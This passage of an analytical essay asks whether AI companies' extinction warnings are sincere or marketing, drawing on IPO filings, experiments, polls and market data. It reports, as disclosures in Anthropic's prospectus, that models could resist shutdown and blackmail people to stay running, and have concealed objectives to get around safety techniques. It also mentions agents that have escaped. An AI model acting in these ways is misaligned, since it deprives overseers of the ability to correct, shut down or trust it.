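OpenAI, by contrast, put off its offering. An Israeli report, Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), says that Altman called an offering in 2026 inadvisable and gave concern about AI safety as the main reason. A delay made only for safety would be a very costly signal of that concern, but OpenAI was already considering one in June because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). By December it expected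 to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that it had reduced the amount it hoped to raise privately because investors were less interested than it expected. The delay therefore doesn't show that Altman was worried about safety, though he may have been.

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, is a better source than interviews. The State of AI, a little-known website, had argued in September that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk until its officers and directors had to sign a document about it. Under American law, investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in such a document. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sell the shares, who can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

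Semafor had wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would phrase "we might cause the end of civilization". Anthropic's lawyers settled on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which advanced AI could pose if people misused it or gave it too much autonomy. Nolan reports that Anthropic also says this concern exists "within our organization". The company warns that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also warns that models could resist shutdown and even blackmail people to stay in operation.

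The length of Anthropic's list of risks proves little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risks, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. But Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks. Shareholders are unlikely to sue a company over a listed risk that never happens, so companies risk little by including too many.

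That would make the warning worthless as evidence if every AI company included one. But only two of the 13 large listed developers that Saeri and colleagues studied acknowledged misalignment, so most of those companies' lawyers evidently did not think the warning necessary. Anthropic's decision to include it is some evidence that its leaders believe it, although most of the other companies' documents date from before the Hugging Face attack.

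The prospectus is more useful where it describes what has already happened, because a court can check that. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that this may make it less able to measure how well aligned they are. It would be reckless for a company to make up such a fault in its product while asking people to invest.

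Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus still plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. This is consistent with Coxon's claim that executives moderate their language in public. If fear attracted investors, the prospectus would be the obvious place to emphasise the danger.

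The warnings did not scare investors away. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78, but it sold them for $83, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. That growth is enough to explain the demand, though the warnings may also have helped.

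After Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of new systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot overrule them if they keep this promise.

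Pausing training could be very expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. One set of agreements alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Leaving those chips idle during a three-month pause would waste about $9.3 billion, though Anthropic could reduce the loss by using some of them to serve customers. A long pause would therefore be a much stronger signal than anything the companies did in 2026.

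Outsiders can now measure what the warnings cost the founders. Most of the founders' shares are locked up for as long as a year, and each 1% fall from the offer price costs the seven of them about $1.5 billion. If the shares regularly fell after Amodei gave a warning and he kept giving them, it would be hard to call the warnings a sales technique. The claim that the warnings are marketing would look much stronger if the shares regularly rose.

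### Sincere people can share a mistake

The evidence of sincerity is stronger for some individuals than for any company. Kokotajlo and Coxon each made a choice that is hard to explain by financial motives, whereas a company's decisions combine the aims of founders, employees, investors and lawyers. Coxon could be sincere even if someone in Anthropic's marketing department welcomed the headlines.

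Even a great sacrifice shows only that a person believes something. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return on 22 October. AI researchers have much better evidence than Miller did, including agents that have escaped. But they hire people who share their concerns, so they could all make the same mistake, like the futurists on the 1990s mailing lists.

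Some invented numbers illustrate how much sincerity can add to the weight of a warning. Suppose a sincere expert would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and, because experts sometimes make mistakes, with probability 0.2 if it were not. A marketer would warn with probability 0.9 either way. A listener who thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real then hears a warning.

| Chance, before the warning, that the speaker is sincere | Chance of danger after the warning |
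|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 100% | 43% |

Learning that an expert is almost certainly sincere raises the estimate a lot in this example, but no sacrifice could raise it above 43%. To go higher, the listener would need a reason to think the expert is right more often than assumed here, or evidence of the danger that doesn't depend on the expert's word.

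## Experiments and polls on how warnings affect the public

If warnings about AI work as advertising, people who hear them should think AI is more powerful and be more eager to buy it or invest in it. If the warnings also distract people, they should make them worry less about the harm AI does now. Researchers have tested the distraction claim directly, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether warnings help to sell AI, so the evidence on sales comes from studies of related questions.

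### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short text below it. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style.

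Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column uses their corrected figures.

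| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
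| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, narrowly |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of these results fits the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter slightly less. The third experiment did not replicate this result. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

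Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, even after reading about catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, although human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps their ratings partly reflect a general unease about AI.

The experiments gave people extra headlines without taking any away. A newspaper's front page has limited space and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, so the topic of extinction might displace discrimination even if every reader cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open how warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines once is also very different from hearing about extinction for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic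 Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly, has said publicly that he was wrong to think extinction warnings would distract from AI's present harms. He doesn't think this has happened in policy either, because campaigners on each issue have often benefited from the other's work. This is one informed observer's judgement, but a critic of extinction warnings might be expected to say the opposite.

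### Whether a warning makes AI seem powerful

AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe rose by about a quarter of a point, which gives the marketing claim some support. But participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixes power with probability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions. Someone can also believe that AI might start a war without believing that it would be useful for everyday work such as accounting.

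Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment included a question about how powerful participants thought AI was, which is closer to what the marketing claim predicts. Their article focuses on the outcomes relevant to distraction, but they have published their data, so other researchers can examine the answers.

A longer warning may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. However, the survey had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants. The survey also didn't measure interest in buying anything.

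### Forbidden fruit

Research on television suggests that a warning can attract customers. Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises three experiments that the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published in 1996. College students read short descriptions of invented films and said how much they wanted to watch them. Warning labels increased their interest in the violent films, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health.

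The effect was strong among people who dislike being told what to do. Adding "viewer discretion is advised" to a label that said a film contained violence also made the film more attractive to students. Bushman and Stack suggested that people resist pressure on their freedom to choose. *Are warning labels a terrible idea?* (2012) includes the abstract of a later experiment with 900 people, which found that warnings attracted viewers of all ages but purely informative labels did not.

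The effect may depend on artificial conditions. In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) point out that the 1996 labels were in capital letters surrounded by asterisks. When they showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren realistic DVD and game covers, the ordinary age and content symbols did not make the products more attractive. They also cite an earlier review of such studies, which found a modest average effect for males and almost none for females.

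The effect seems unlikely to carry over to business software. A warning about a violent film also advertises the violence, which some viewers want. But a hospital buying a program to schedule operations does not want one that might escape human control, and whoever chooses it may have to defend the choice to a board. AI companies also don't usually tell businesses to avoid their products, so a manager has no prohibition to resist.

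The closer parallel is a product that people cannot get. Gosselt and colleagues describe a study in which students ranked an album higher after learning that it was the only one of nine declared legally obscene in Britain. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos might have made the model more desirable in the same way. But companies also had a practical reason to want the model, which could find flaws in their software before an attacker did.

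People who want the public to act on AI risk have found that warning of extinction works poorly. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't connect extinction with their own lives. It recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to create demand for regulation.

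This is only indirect evidence against the marketing claim, because a message that fails to start a campaign could still sell software. But it suggests that a company trying to interest ordinary customers would do better with another subject. The AI commercials Serazio studied are consistent with this, since their themes included efficiency and entrepreneurship.

### What the polls measure

NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered American voters around the beginning of March. 57% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, while 34% said the reverse. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, reports that 26% of the same voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones.

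The result depends partly on the choices offered. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) describes a May poll in which 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% chose "neither agree nor disagree". NBC surveyed only registered voters, which may also explain part of the difference.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expect a positive one. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in late June, up from 38% in 2022.

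Almost all of that increase came between 2022 and 2023. Since then, concern has hardly moved while use of ChatGPT has more than doubled.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of the ChatGPT question in 2026, but that is unlikely to explain such a long rise. People evidently started using AI without becoming more worried about it overall. Many also use it despite their worries. In NBC's survey, 56% of voters had recently used an AI platform, so at least 13% both use AI and think its risks outweigh its benefits.

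None of these questions mentions extinction, so the answers can't show how far warnings about it have shaped opinion. People have other reasons to be concerned. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

### How investors react

Some investors think alarm is good for AI companies. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence says that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. He thinks a company promoting a share offering wants the attention. The investor Paul Kedrosky says other investors fear that the warnings could lead the White House to take part of a company. An analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P says the end of civilisation doesn't usually come up in his meetings. These are opinions, and the article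 does not measure how any warning affected a company's value.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) come closer to a test in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, using ratings of how well companies manage environmental, social and governance risks. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares of badly rated companies did about four percentage points worse than those of well-rated ones, after allowing for how much each company might gain from AI. Badly rated companies also did worse after OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, which raised concerns about safety. Both effects were strongest among companies with the most exposure to AI.

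This suggests that investors value companies less if they might handle AI badly. But Ceccarelli and Wang wanted to study businesses that use AI, so they left out technology companies, and their result doesn't show whether fear raises the value of companies that make AI. They were also considering risks like data breaches, not extinction.

A warning appeared to move the stock market in February 2026. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) describes a 7,000-word memo about a hypothetical future in which companies rush to replace workers with AI. After the memo came out, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.04% and IBM's shares fell 13.15%, according to Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years*.

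The memo warned that AI would succeed too well, and the companies that lost value were ones AI might replace. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so there was no share price to show whether the warning made them more valuable. One bad day is also limited evidence. Earlier that month, a press release from a company that used to sell karaoke machines apparently set off a fall in trucking shares, and Axios' *The AI scare trade accelerates* (2026) adds that nobody really knows why the market moves.

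### Why revenue and alarm rise together

Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year when some of its researchers were warning about extinction. A critic can argue that fear drove the sales. Someone who believes the warnings can argue that more powerful models increased both sales and fear, which would make the sales evidence for the warnings.

Anthropic's revenue figure doesn't show whether the warnings attracted customers or frightened them away. Better models alone might have multiplied revenue by twelve, with the warnings attracting enough extra customers to make it thirteen. Or better models alone might have multiplied it by fifteen, with the warnings frightening away enough customers to reduce it to thirteen.

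*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the earlier boom: ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and the faster development then made people more worried. Nvidia's rise shows that a company can do very well while its chief executive dismisses such warnings, though other people's warnings may have helped Nvidia.

The believer's inference is no better, because customers pay for software that is useful, and useful software need not threaten humanity. A spreadsheet program can earn billions without posing such a threat.

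### A test of whether warnings sell

A better experiment would randomly assign people who buy software for companies to read one of three descriptions of the same AI product, all with the same price and test results. The first would include a statement from the maker that advanced AI could end humanity, the second an equally long statement from the maker that it will transform the economy, and the third no statement. The researchers would then ask the buyers how capable the product seemed and let them spend part of a real budget on a trial of the product.

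Everyone needs to see the same test results because a warning often contains good news about the product. For example, a buyer who read Anthropic's announcement of Mythos might have been impressed that the model had found software flaws and not cared about the danger.

If 10% of buyers would take the trial without a warning and 12% with one, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many corporate buyers would be expensive, but an AI company could run a similar test on ordinary customers through its website.

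For investors, researchers could now use Anthropic's share price. They would estimate how the shares normally move with the market and calculate what was left over on the day of each warning:

unexplained return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day

Researchers measuring how warnings affect a company's share price would have to exclude days with other news about the company, such as a new model. If the shares typically moved by 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, researchers would need about 125 separate warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1%. A few large rises or falls after Amodei's speeches would therefore be very weak evidence that the warnings affected the price.
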